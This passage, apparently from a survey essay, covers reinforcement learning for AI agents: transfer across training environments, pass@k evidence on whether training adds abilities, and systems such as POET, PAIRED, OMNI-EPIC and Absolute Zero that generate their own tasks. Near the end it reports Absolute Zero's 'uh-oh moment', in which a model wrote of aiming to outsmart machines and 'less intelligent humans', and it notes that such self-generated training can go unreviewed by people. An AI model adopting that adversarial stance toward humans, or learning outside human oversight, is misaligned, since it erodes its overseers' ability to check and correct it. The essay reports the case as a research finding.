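The other experiment compared adding demonstrations with adding worlds. Going from 6,400 to 20,000 demonstrations in the same worlds hardly changed the WebVoyager score (54.8% to 55.6%), and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. Both WebVoyager scores were measured without the hosted browser, which websites are less likely to block. Adding worlds kept raising the average score in the synthetic worlds, and the WebVoyager score was highest with the full set of worlds.

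### Recombining skills the model already has

If a model already has most of the skills a new task needs, reinforcement learning may only have to teach it when to use them. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, propose this explanation for agents that work through a computer's command line. They distinguish skills, such as writing a correct search command, from behaviours that span many steps, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that keeps failing. On their hypothesis, earlier training supplies the skills and reinforcement learning mainly shapes the behaviours that combine them. (Whether it can also add new abilities is a separate dispute.)

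To test this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 record which of 60 skills appeared in a model's attempts at 589 tasks, before and after reinforcement learning. Skills that appeared together before training still tended to do so afterwards, with a correlation of 0.83. The pattern of which tasks drew on similar skills changed much more, with a correlation of 0.27. The researchers also tried to predict success from behaviours and from the presence of skills. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions from behaviours scored 0.74 after training, and those from skills scored about 0.55.

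This is suggestive, but a fixed list of 60 skills can't be used to find new ones, and an agent may use a skill badly. Habits that predict success also may not cause it. Agents that checked their work before finishing succeeded more often, but rewarding that habit brought no overall improvement, while penalising repetitive loops did help.

The hypothesis implies that accurate graders matter more than the number of environments. Yao and colleagues examined TMax, a collection of about 15,000 synthetic command-line environments, and found at least one quality problem in more than 60% of them. Their recipe, River, keeps about 3,500. Across models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with River produced gains that were on average 106% larger than TMax's on the Terminal-Bench-Lite benchmark and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

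Better graders may be only part of the reason. The filter also removed tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice, which made the collection easier to learn from. The TMax figures came from that project's own report, and the River team changed a few details of the training setup.

They also varied the kinds of task used in training, and tested on about 300 held-out tasks of all eight kinds. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 32.3% of these before reinforcement learning. It solved 53.9% after training on all eight kinds, 55.2% on six, 53.6% on four and 49.2% on two. The two kinds were debugging and system administration, practised in about 800 environments, but the model's success still rose from 29.2% to 47.7% on data tasks and from 45.5% to 57.6% on numerical tasks.

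River's "environments" differ mainly in their files, goals and graders. The agent always works through a command line, so in most respects these are new tasks in a known environment. The results show that training on a few kinds of command-line work can improve performance on other kinds. Such transfer is easier than transfer to a program with different controls.

### Does adding environments help?

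Several studies vary the number of environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) used 50, 75 and 85 environments and found that models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters improved on unfamiliar tool-use tasks with each increase. The second increase brought a smaller gain, but it added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first.

The project combines imitation with reinforcement learning, so its results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A larger pool of environments probably also meant more tasks. In Meta's *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B did better on external mathematics tests after training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments than after training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. This favours variety, since the more varied set was smaller, but the source of the problems also changed. *Agent-World*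 (2026) describes a far larger pool of 1,978 environments, each with its own database and tools. Its 8-billion-parameter model beat models of similar size from rival projects on three sets of tool-use tests, but those projects also differ from it in other ways.

In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) kept the total computing budget fixed while adding training environments from a pool of 200 image-based environments. Adding environments sometimes raised scores and sometimes lowered them, and a carefully chosen set of 30 beat the full pool. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the single-step success rate in held-out environments was 13.8% before training, 17.6% after training on the full pool, 17.9% with 30 picked at random and 21.0% with the chosen 30. On multi-step tasks, the full pool lowered the score from 9.5 to 8.3, while the chosen set raised it to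 12.2.

The selection method selects environments that use different abilities and avoids pairs whose updates push the model in opposing directions. Without the check for opposing updates, the average relative gain in held-out environments fell from 40.3% to 2.8%. But with a fixed training budget, the model gets less practice in each environment as the pool grows, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have had enough in some. Their result is evidence against adding environments indiscriminately, but it doesn't show that a large pool would still do worse with a larger budget.

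### Why the results seem to conflict

Differences between environments explain part of the disagreement, if they include more than differences in subject. Training on SearchQA helped with WebShop because both reward good searches. Training on BabyAI hurt the larger Qwen model in WebShop because it encouraged a habit that failed there. *Gym-V* (2026) found the same kind of failure in visual puzzles, with the worst losses when a default strategy from training was wrong in the new setting. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six social tasks and found the clearest transfer between tasks with a similar structure of interaction. Corecraft and its outside benchmarks all involve choosing tools and filling in their inputs correctly. Pushing boxes and buying shoes have much less in common.

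Training one model on a mixture of environments can lower its scores more when the environments are presented as images than as text. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, training on a mixture lowered the average score by 1.3% with text, compared with training a separate model for each environment. When the same environments were presented as images, the loss was 10.7%.

A model's existing skills can make reinforcement learning more effective, but they can also be lost during it. Yao and colleagues gave models 13,600 demonstrations from either a narrow or a broad range of sources. The two groups scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the broadly prepared group was clearly better afterwards. Its extra skills were useful only once reinforcement learning had taught it to use them. Meta's study was designed to detect lost skills. It prepared the model to have some success in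 most of the test environments, because a score that starts near zero has almost no room to fall.

Model size is the hardest factor to judge. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports that small models are more easily misled by noisy rewards and learn strategies that transfer poorly. Corecraft's model has about 45 times as many parameters as Meta's, which may be why it improved outside its training environment. But the two Qwen models improved by almost the same amount on average, even though one is more than twice the size of the other. The Corecraft team trained only one model, so these studies don't show whether an 8-billion-parameter model would have improved with the same training.

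## Whether training adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to do things it couldn't do before, or it might only make the model produce its best existing solutions more often. If it only does the latter, the model won't be able to do tasks outside its prior knowledge, no matter how many environments a company builds. The strong form of the claim would then be doubtful, but the weak form could still be true, because an agent that uses its knowledge more reliably should do better in new settings.

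### Success over many attempts

The usual way to look for hidden abilities is to let a model try the same problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a $1-0.98^{128}$, or about 92%, chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. This chance is called pass@128. Researchers average pass@k over a benchmark and compare a trained model with its base model, the same model before reinforcement learning. If the base model can solve a problem within a few hundred attempts, training probably didn't create the ability to solve it.

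By the same arithmetic, a model learns little from hard tasks. A group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal in GRPO. At a 2% success rate, all eight attempts in a group fail about 85% of the time ($0.98^8$), so only about one group in seven provides a signal. At 0.01%, about one group in 1,250 does. At zero, no group does, which is the zero-signal problem.

Averages can hide opposite changes on different problems. Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%. But with more attempts per problem, the trained model's average can't exceed 50%, because it never solves B. The base model overtakes it at nine attempts (a crossover) and reaches 96% at 128.

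### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported crossovers like this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Its main comparison used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, each before and after GRPO training on mathematics problems. The six test benchmarks ranged from grade-school arithmetic to competition problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts.

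The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

The method can detect new abilities. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored clearly above its base model across the whole curve. A smaller experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also supports Yue and colleagues' view. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29 grade-school problems it had previously got wrong, but the base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

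### How solid the crossovers are

Many published crossovers are weaker evidence than they look. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) counts a crossover as real only if the trained model is significantly ahead of the base model at some number of attempts and significantly behind it at a larger number. Of nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, one narrowly met this standard, and none did after correction for the number of comparisons.

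The limit on response length also matters, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Base models often write longer answers, so a tight limit cuts off more of their answers. On the same 1,000 problems, a trained model called DeepScaleR-1.5B showed no crossover with a limit of 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With 16,000 tokens, a crossover appeared but could have been noise, and with 32,000 it was statistically supported.

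Yang also tested ProRL, the best-known attempt to get past the base model's limits by training for longer. The ProRL team had argued in 2025 that prolonged training across diverse domains lets a model solve new kinds of problems, notably puzzles built from letters that the base model did poorly on. Yang gave the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model 1,060 new competition problems and a 32,000-token limit. It scored 11.4 points above its base model with one attempt per problem but 2.1 points below with 128. The base model overtook it somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts.

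These figures imply that ProRL solved 11 problems that the base model missed in all 128 attempts, but never solved 33 that the base model had solved at least once. On those 33, it usually finished its answer normally but kept reaching the same wrong result. Training also had uneven effects on two problems that the base model had each solved in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

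This counts against the idea that longer training widens a model's abilities everywhere. But the base model already solved 60% of these competition problems on the first attempt, so the result doesn't refute ProRL's claim about unfamiliar puzzles. Longer training can also run into trouble. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), by much the same team, describes a run whose programming scores suddenly collapsed. The team restored progress by restarting the optimiser and replacing the reference copy that limits how far the model can drift.

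The base model doesn't always overtake the trained one as the number of attempts grows. Of the two 7-billion-parameter models that Yang tested in the same way, one stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 128, and the other ended roughly level. In a controlled experiment, Yang trained one small model with four versions of GRPO. All four resulting models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 attempts, they trailed it by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, which was within the margin of error, while a version trained on worked solutions was still 24 problems ahead of the base model.

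Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that such losses are unavoidable under certain assumptions. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a correct answer or a passed test.) In Liu's model, training shifts probability among a fixed set of strategies. Take two of them, $i$ and $j$, with average success rates $f_i$ and $f_j$. Training for a time $\tau$ multiplies the ratio of $i$'s probability to $j$'s by

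$$e^{\tau (f_i - f_j)}$$

so probability moves towards the more successful strategy.

Suppose one strategy solves 80% of problems and another solves only the remaining 20%. If a model goes from using each strategy half the time to using the first 90% of the time, its pass@1 rises from 50% to 74%, but its success rate on the problems that need the second strategy drops from 50% to 10%. When each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 from changing this mix must lower success on some problems. A crossover also requires success to fall on the hardest problems.

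Liu concludes from a theorem that reinforcement learning can't expand the range of problems a model can solve. But the theorem assumes a fixed list of strategies with fixed success rates, which already excludes learning a new one. It explains why training a model to favor some of its existing strategies has a drawback, but it doesn't show that training can't add new strategies.

### Problems the base model never solves

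A better test of whether training adds abilities is to start from problems on which the base model scores zero. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of such problems called DELTA. One part is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for the game, so neither could have been in any model's training text.

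The experiment used a family of puzzles in which a factory must accept only tapes containing a given colour pattern, with 742 for training and 100 for testing. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of them in 128 attempts each. It failed at least 12,800 times on the test set, so its average success rate was almost certainly below about 0.02%.

Ordinary GRPO made no progress, as expected from the zero-signal problem. The researchers then rewarded the model for the fraction of test cases its program passed. This partial credit stopped helping after about 100 updates. The model still produced almost no complete solutions, but its success rate was no longer zero. The researchers then switched back to pass-or-fail grading. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for roughly 450 more updates, and then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

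This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an ability that the base model effectively lacked. However, the training relied on a grader that gave credit for partial progress, and even then the model never found a complete solution in a harder family of puzzles. Practice on easier puzzles about matching patterns could replace the partial credit in preparing the model for the target family, but practice on equally difficult puzzles about reading colours as numbers could not.

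Sun and colleagues also trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It practised with moving boxes and with gravity separately. After training, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined features like these, compared with almost none before. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different idea, such as recognising starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path forever.

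In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) went further by controlling everything their model had learned. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings one rule at a time. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". They then rewarded the model for reaching the right final symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems step by step.

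On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each, while the trained model could solve some within 16 attempts. The trained model had learned shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a", and it reused them on later problems. A model trained only to copy its own successes improved faster at first but then stalled, partly because it copied the invalid steps in solutions that had succeeded by luck. GRPO, by contrast, discourages steps that are more common in failures.

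The shortcuts appeared only if earlier training had included long runs of consecutive reductions, and not if the same share of reductions was scattered among other steps. The researchers repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, while its starting version rarely solved any within 1,024. The trained model also applied a shortcut that training had never required, correctly in seven of nine circuits.

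The token limit made these problems hard, so the base models might have solved many of them step by step with more tokens. The trained models learned new procedures, but that is a smaller achievement than solving problems whose individual steps are unknown.

### Combining known skills

Many researchers now think that new abilities come from combining old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model a set of functions that each turn one string of text into another. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the output of another. The model learned to solve combinations it had never practised, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model on the same data with next-token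 prediction had none of these effects.

Yuan and colleagues explain in a post about the work that practice on the individual functions wasn't enough. Results in mathematics are similar. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate skills after reinforcement learning but usually failed when a problem required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills helped much less with combined tasks. The bouncing-ball programs are an exception, which Sun and colleagues say is because code is easy to combine by merging modules.

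Training on short combinations can prepare a model for longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second required the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4% after this training, compared with 40.3% after training on ordinary problems. At 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. The shape of a combination also affects how early models learn it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models learned expressions with evenly balanced parts before long, lopsided ones.

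Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, it didn't improve at all, even though it had every individual skill. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

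The zero-signal problem may explain much of the difference. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions was still below 3% accuracy after 80 million tokens. A model first trained on composed examples began reinforcement learning at about 40% and reached about 50% with half as many tokens in total. A model that almost never completes a chain by chance needs easier chains or some demonstrations before rewards can help.

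*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a broader explanation of the disagreement. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when earlier training had left room for improvement and the practice tasks were at the edge of the model's competence. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and code, which are common in models' earlier training data, whereas Yuan's and Sun's teams invented tasks that were not in that data.

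"Sharpening" existing skills can also greatly improve performance on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts ($0.5^{20}$). If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time. The model could already do every step, but in practice it couldn't complete the whole task before training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that improving solvable sub-tasks lets a model build solutions that the base model lacked. Yao and colleagues' recombination hypothesis for command-line agents is also consistent with this.

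### Learning to reason before reading

If training on text first limits what reinforcement learning can find, one remedy is to reverse the order. In the position paper *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) propose that models first learn to reason from rewards and only later train on human text. They think that predicting text encourages a model to rely on surface patterns, and that later reinforcement learning can't fully undo this. They were inspired by AlphaZero, which learned without human games and surpassed AlphaGo, an earlier program that had started from them.

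The obvious obstacle is the most extreme form of the zero-signal problem. A model choosing at random from a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens has about one chance in $10^{46}$ of producing a particular ten-token answer. Han and colleagues would therefore start with artificial tasks that use only a few symbols, gradually make them harder, and then transfer the learned reasoning to language. They would also keep factual knowledge in a separate memory, so that the reasoning part works on small amounts of information at a time.

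Han and colleagues tested part of the idea in Go on a nine-by-nine board. An agent trained by reinforcement learning alone won every game against one that only imitated expert players. They then gave the imitator reinforcement learning too, with a penalty for straying from its original play. The first agent won 66% of games against it when the penalty was mild and 92% when it was stronger, so the penalty explains at least part of the difference. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both agents could end up equally good.

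Their language experiment used Qwen 1.5B, which had already learned from text, to answer multiple-choice questions about which vectors are perpendicular. Reinforcement learning raised its test accuracy from 89% to 93%. When they first trained it on questions paired with bare answers, accuracy fell to 80%, because the model learned to answer without working through the steps. This is a good argument against fine-tuning on bare answers, but it provides little evidence about text training in general.

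Abdulsalam and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since their model could discover shortcuts only after the right kind of predictive training. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that learning from scratch would be expensive and that badly chosen artificial tasks might limit a model as much as human text does.

### What pass@k can settle

Comparing pass@k can show that the base model could already find a solution in a practical number of attempts, but it can't show that the model completely lacked an ability. A language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would write almost any solution. Yue and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to realistic numbers of attempts, up to about a thousand.

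The choice of $k$ can therefore decide the answer. Yang points out that a model will usually fail all 256 attempts at a problem whether its success rate is 0.1% or 0.001%. With 4,096 attempts, it would have a 98% chance of solving the problem at the higher rate and a 4% chance at the lower. Crossovers at 200 attempts also matter little to a company that will run a task only once.

Lucky guesses may also inflate base models' scores at large values of $k$. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing uniformly would have a 64% chance of answering a given problem correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess uniformly, but a model with more varied answers has more chances to be lucky. In Yang's controlled experiment, the base model gave an average of 18 different answers per problem, compared with about four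 after GRPO.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the models had guessed their answers by reading the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest competition problems, the base model had one for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing doesn't seem to explain their overall result, but these samples are small. Guessing is less of a concern with code, because a program is unlikely to pass a thorough set of tests by chance.

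A high pass@k is also useful only if something can pick out a good attempt. A proof checker can do this for an open conjecture, so a proof that appears once in 10,000 attempts is valuable, and training that removes such rare proofs could be harmful. But nobody can try 10,000 business plans and keep the best, so raising the success rate from 0.01% to 50% would amount to a new ability for that task, even if the base model could already have written such a plan.

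## Systems that generate their own training environments

An agent stops learning from a fixed set of tasks once it can solve them all. People can write harder tasks, but that is slow and expensive. Some researchers instead have a program generate environments and adapt them as the agent improves. If the program could keep doing this indefinitely, the agent might eventually practise on tasks nobody had thought of.

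### One turn of the loop

Most of these systems repeat the same steps. A generator proposes an environment, and the system checks that it runs and that its task has a solution. An agent attempts the task, and the system keeps or discards the task depending on how the agent did. The agent then trains on the tasks that remain.

A typical example is the day spa in Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026), a collection of environments for agents that use software tools. A language model wrote a small database of treatments and therapists, three tools for reading it and making bookings, a customer's request for a Swedish massage, a solution, and a grader that looks for the right booking. A program then checked that the grader rejected the original database and accepted the one the solution produced. This check catches tasks that are broken or already solved. But the same model wrote both the solution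 and the grader, so if it misread the request, both could be wrong in the same way and still pass the check.

GPT-5-mini then attempted the task 20 times and had to succeed in at least 80% of attempts. The generator made four harder versions by adding data, budget limits, irrelevant tools or spelling mistakes, and aimed each at a lower range of success rates. In the hardest, a pregnant customer asks for a massage with light pressure. GLM-5.1, a stronger model, solved this version in 22% of attempts. When it failed, it usually booked the "Prenatal Massage", which sounds right but is listed in the database as medium pressure.

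Prime Intellect used this process to generate 4,504 tasks in 1,040 domains. The tasks don't adapt to the agent in training, because the company generated them in advance and set their difficulty based on GPT-5-mini's results. GLM-5.1 already succeeds in 79% of attempts at the hardest level, so the company sees little room to improve that model with the current tasks.

Reinforcement learning on these tasks raised another model's average reward from 30% to about 70%, measured during training. The gains on held-out tests came from imitation. After a base model with 30 billion parameters was trained on 4,417 of GLM-5.1's attempts, its score rose from 18.9% to 52.3% on BFCL, which tests calling software functions, and from 0.6% to 12.1% on MCP-Atlas, which tests longer work with real tools. The environments can therefore produce useful demonstrations, but these results don't show whether reinforcement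 learning in them transfers to other tasks.

Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on that question in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*. They turn programming exercises into environments by splitting a known solution into tools. In one, the agent must find the number closest to a target in a sorted list, but it can look up only one position at a time. The original solution supplies the correct answers, so grading doesn't depend on a model's interpretation of the task. To check that the tools are sufficient, a language model writes ten programs that use them, and at least one must pass every test. About 13,000 environments passed this check and the later filters. Reinforcement learning in them raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by 8.7 percentage points on τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark outside the training set. Like Prime Intellect's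 tasks, though, these environments stay fixed, and each one starts from an existing exercise.

### Terrain that evolves

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) develops environments and agents together. Each agent controls a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world, where the ground starts flat and can later have gaps, stumps and rough patches. POET maintains many terrains at once, each with its own agent. It makes altered copies of the terrains, keeps the copies that seem challenging but achievable, and trains an agent on each. It also periodically tests agents on one another's terrains and replaces a terrain's agent when another does better there.

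An earlier algorithm kept a new maze only if a current agent could solve it, so difficulty could rise only through random drift. POET also keeps a terrain that no current agent can cross, provided that one seems likely to learn how with practice.

POET solved terrains that agents couldn't learn by training on them from the start or by following a curriculum that built up to them gradually. Exchanging agents between terrains was essential, because the best preparation for one terrain was sometimes practice on another that didn't look like a step towards it. This is a good argument for generating practice tasks automatically, since a designer who picks them by hand will miss some useful ones if they are hard to recognise in advance.

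But POET ends up with a separate specialist for each terrain, so it doesn't show that one agent can handle terrain it has never encountered. It can also vary only the features its designers made adjustable, and *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about self-play, where an agent improves by competing with other agents. An agent that only plays Go won't learn to write poetry, however strong its opponents become.

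### A game between three players

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) trains a generator to choose the settings of an environment, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Choosing them at random rarely produces anything like a maze. Rewarding the generator whenever the agent fails is worse, because the generator can earn its reward by walling off the goal.

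Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent. The protagonist $\pi^P$ is the agent they want to train, and the antagonist $\pi^A$ is on the generator's side. For settings $\theta$, with $U_\theta$ as an agent's total reward, the estimated regret is

$$\text{regret}_\theta = U_\theta(\pi^A) - U_\theta(\pi^P)$$

The generator and the antagonist are trained to increase the gap between the antagonist's score and the protagonist's, and the protagonist is trained to reduce it. The generator gets no reward for impossible mazes, which both agents fail, or for easy ones, which both solve. It is rewarded for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so it has to find harder ones as the protagonist learns. To reduce noise, each agent makes several attempts at a maze, and the generator's reward is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average.

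Suppose the players reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Dennis and colleagues show that the generator then produces the environments where the protagonist falls furthest short of the best policy. The protagonist's aim in this game is minimax regret, which means making its largest shortfall as small as possible:

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\theta}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'} U_\theta(\pi') - U_\theta(\pi)\Big]$$

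They also prove that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then a minimax-regret policy does too. This holds when every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, meaning that the gap between success scores and failure scores is larger than the spread within either group.

Suppose, for example, that failures score between 0 and 0.1 and successes between 0.8 and 1. A policy that succeeds wherever it can has a regret of at most 0.2 in a solvable maze and at most 0.1 in an unsolvable one. A policy that fails even one solvable maze has a regret of at least 0.7 there, so minimising the worst-case regret rules out such a policy. Training on random mazes gives no such guarantee, because an agent can get a high average while failing every maze of some rare kind.

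The guarantee covers only the environments that the generator can produce, and it holds only at equilibrium, which training may never reach. The regret estimate also depends on the antagonist's skill. If a maze is solvable but neither agent can solve it yet, its estimated regret is zero and the generator gets no reward for proposing it.

PAIRED's agents did better on difficult hand-designed environments than agents trained with random settings or with a generator rewarded only for making them fail. These environments were new layouts of a familiar kind, so the result concerns the lower degrees of novelty. Researchers have also studied minimax regret as a safety measure.

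### Why a coin toss can look worth practising

Nobody knows the best possible score on a newly invented task, so many systems use a measure that needs only the agent's own results. One is learnability, the $p(1-p)$ measure from Kinetix. Here is how it compares with true regret on four tasks, taking each score as a success rate:

| Task | Agent's score | Best possible score | Regret | Learnability |
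|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the edge of ability | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| Guessing a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both measures give the first two tasks low scores. In the coin toss, no policy can beat chance, so there is nothing to learn and regret is zero, but learnability is the highest any task can have. Scoring random tasks this highly may do little harm when a system chooses from existing levels that contain few of them. It is more serious when learnability is a generator's reward, because the generator can learn to produce tasks with random outcomes.

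Regret measures how much better some policy could do, which isn't necessarily how much the agent being trained can improve. For example, a language model might be asked to work out, without running any code, the last digit of a number that a program has thoroughly scrambled. The regret is high because a computer can get this right every time, but the model may never learn to do it. Estimates of regret can also be poor, which may be why choosing levels by estimated regret didn't help in Kinetix.

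### Environments written as code

POET and PAIRED search small spaces of environments. A language model can write environments as programs, which makes the space much larger, but many of the tasks in it are pointless. An agent could keep learning to kick a ball into a goal from slightly different positions indefinitely. Each version might be new and learnable, so neither of the measures above would exclude it.

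*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to judge which tasks are interesting, on the theory that these models have learned human ideas of what is novel and worthwhile. The system keeps an archive of tasks that its agents have learned or failed to learn. A language model reads several similar tasks from the archive and proposes a new one, and a model then writes code for the world, the reward and a success check. Next, a language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and can reject it as uninteresting. An agent then practises the task, starting with the skills of the agent that learned the most similar one. If the agent fails, the system can make the task easier to learn.

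In one run with a simulated robot, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and the judge rejected one. The agents had already crossed a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the system proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross it. A longer run of 200 rounds skipped the training and assumed that agents could learn every task. It started with three simple tasks and went on to tasks with moving platforms, buttons and levers. Tasks were less varied when the researchers removed the archive or stopped asking for interesting tasks.

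Faldor and colleagues also asked 50 people to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and the people agreed with the automatic success check 72.7% of the time. Later tasks therefore build on many wrong verdicts. The researchers trained a specialist for each task, as in POET, and say they provide no evidence of generalisation across tasks. OMNI-EPIC is therefore evidence about inventing tasks, and it reports no held-out gain.

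### One model sets the problems and solves them

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the same language model proposes problems and solves them. Each problem has a short Python program, an input and an output. The model writes the program and the input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or reconstruct the program from examples. Python checks the answer, so nobody has to supply solutions. The process started from one program that returns its input unchanged.

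If the solver's success rate on a problem is $p$, the proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if } 0<p<1 \\ 0 & \text{if } p=0 \text{ or } p=1 \end{cases}$$

This reward favours the hardest problems that the solver sometimes gets right. It also gives more credit than learnability does to problems solved by lucky guesses. A problem that the solver guesses correctly one time in ten earns 0.9, compared with 0.09 under learnability. To keep out random programs, the system forbids random functions and runs each program twice, rejecting it if the outputs differ. A program whose output depends on a hidden coin toss would still pass the second check half the time.

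The training improved results on standard benchmarks it didn't include. A 7-billion-parameter coding model that had practised only on problems about programs rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics. Its equally weighted average across the two subjects rose by 10.2 points. That average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter model. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-written mathematics problems.

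"Zero data" refers only to this stage, since the models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tested whether the training had added abilities. The trained models did better than the base models with a few attempts per problem. With many attempts, the base models did slightly better, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. The training seems to have helped the models use existing abilities better more than it gave them new ones. Chae and colleagues also replaced the proposer's reward with one that peaks at a 50% success rate, and final accuracy fell by 2%. The exact formula may matter less than the argument about coin tosses implies, at least when the system already excludes most random programs.

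It is also unclear how much the invented problems contributed. A commenter on the LessWrong post *absolute zero alpha zero for llm* pointed to another experiment, in which training repeatedly on one or two questions for up to 2,000 steps produced nearly the same gains as training on thousands of questions. If a model can improve that much from so few questions, a higher score after self-play doesn't prove that the variety of the problems helped. The commenter thought that generating tasks for a particular purpose might still matter.

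Zhao and colleagues reported a worrying output that they called an "uh-oh moment". While designing a problem, the Llama model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The instructions had asked for a difficult puzzle, described it as an IQ test, and rewarded the model when the solver struggled, so the output may just be an exaggerated version of the assignment. One passage isn't evidence of a lasting goal, but it does show that an agent can train on a generated task without anyone having read or approved the reasoning behind it. Zhao and colleagues concluded that such systems may still need oversight.

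### Training the designer of whole environments

Each problem in Absolute Zero ends after one answer. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes complete environments in which an agent acts over many turns. The same model serves as both designer and agent, and reinforcement learning improves it in both roles.

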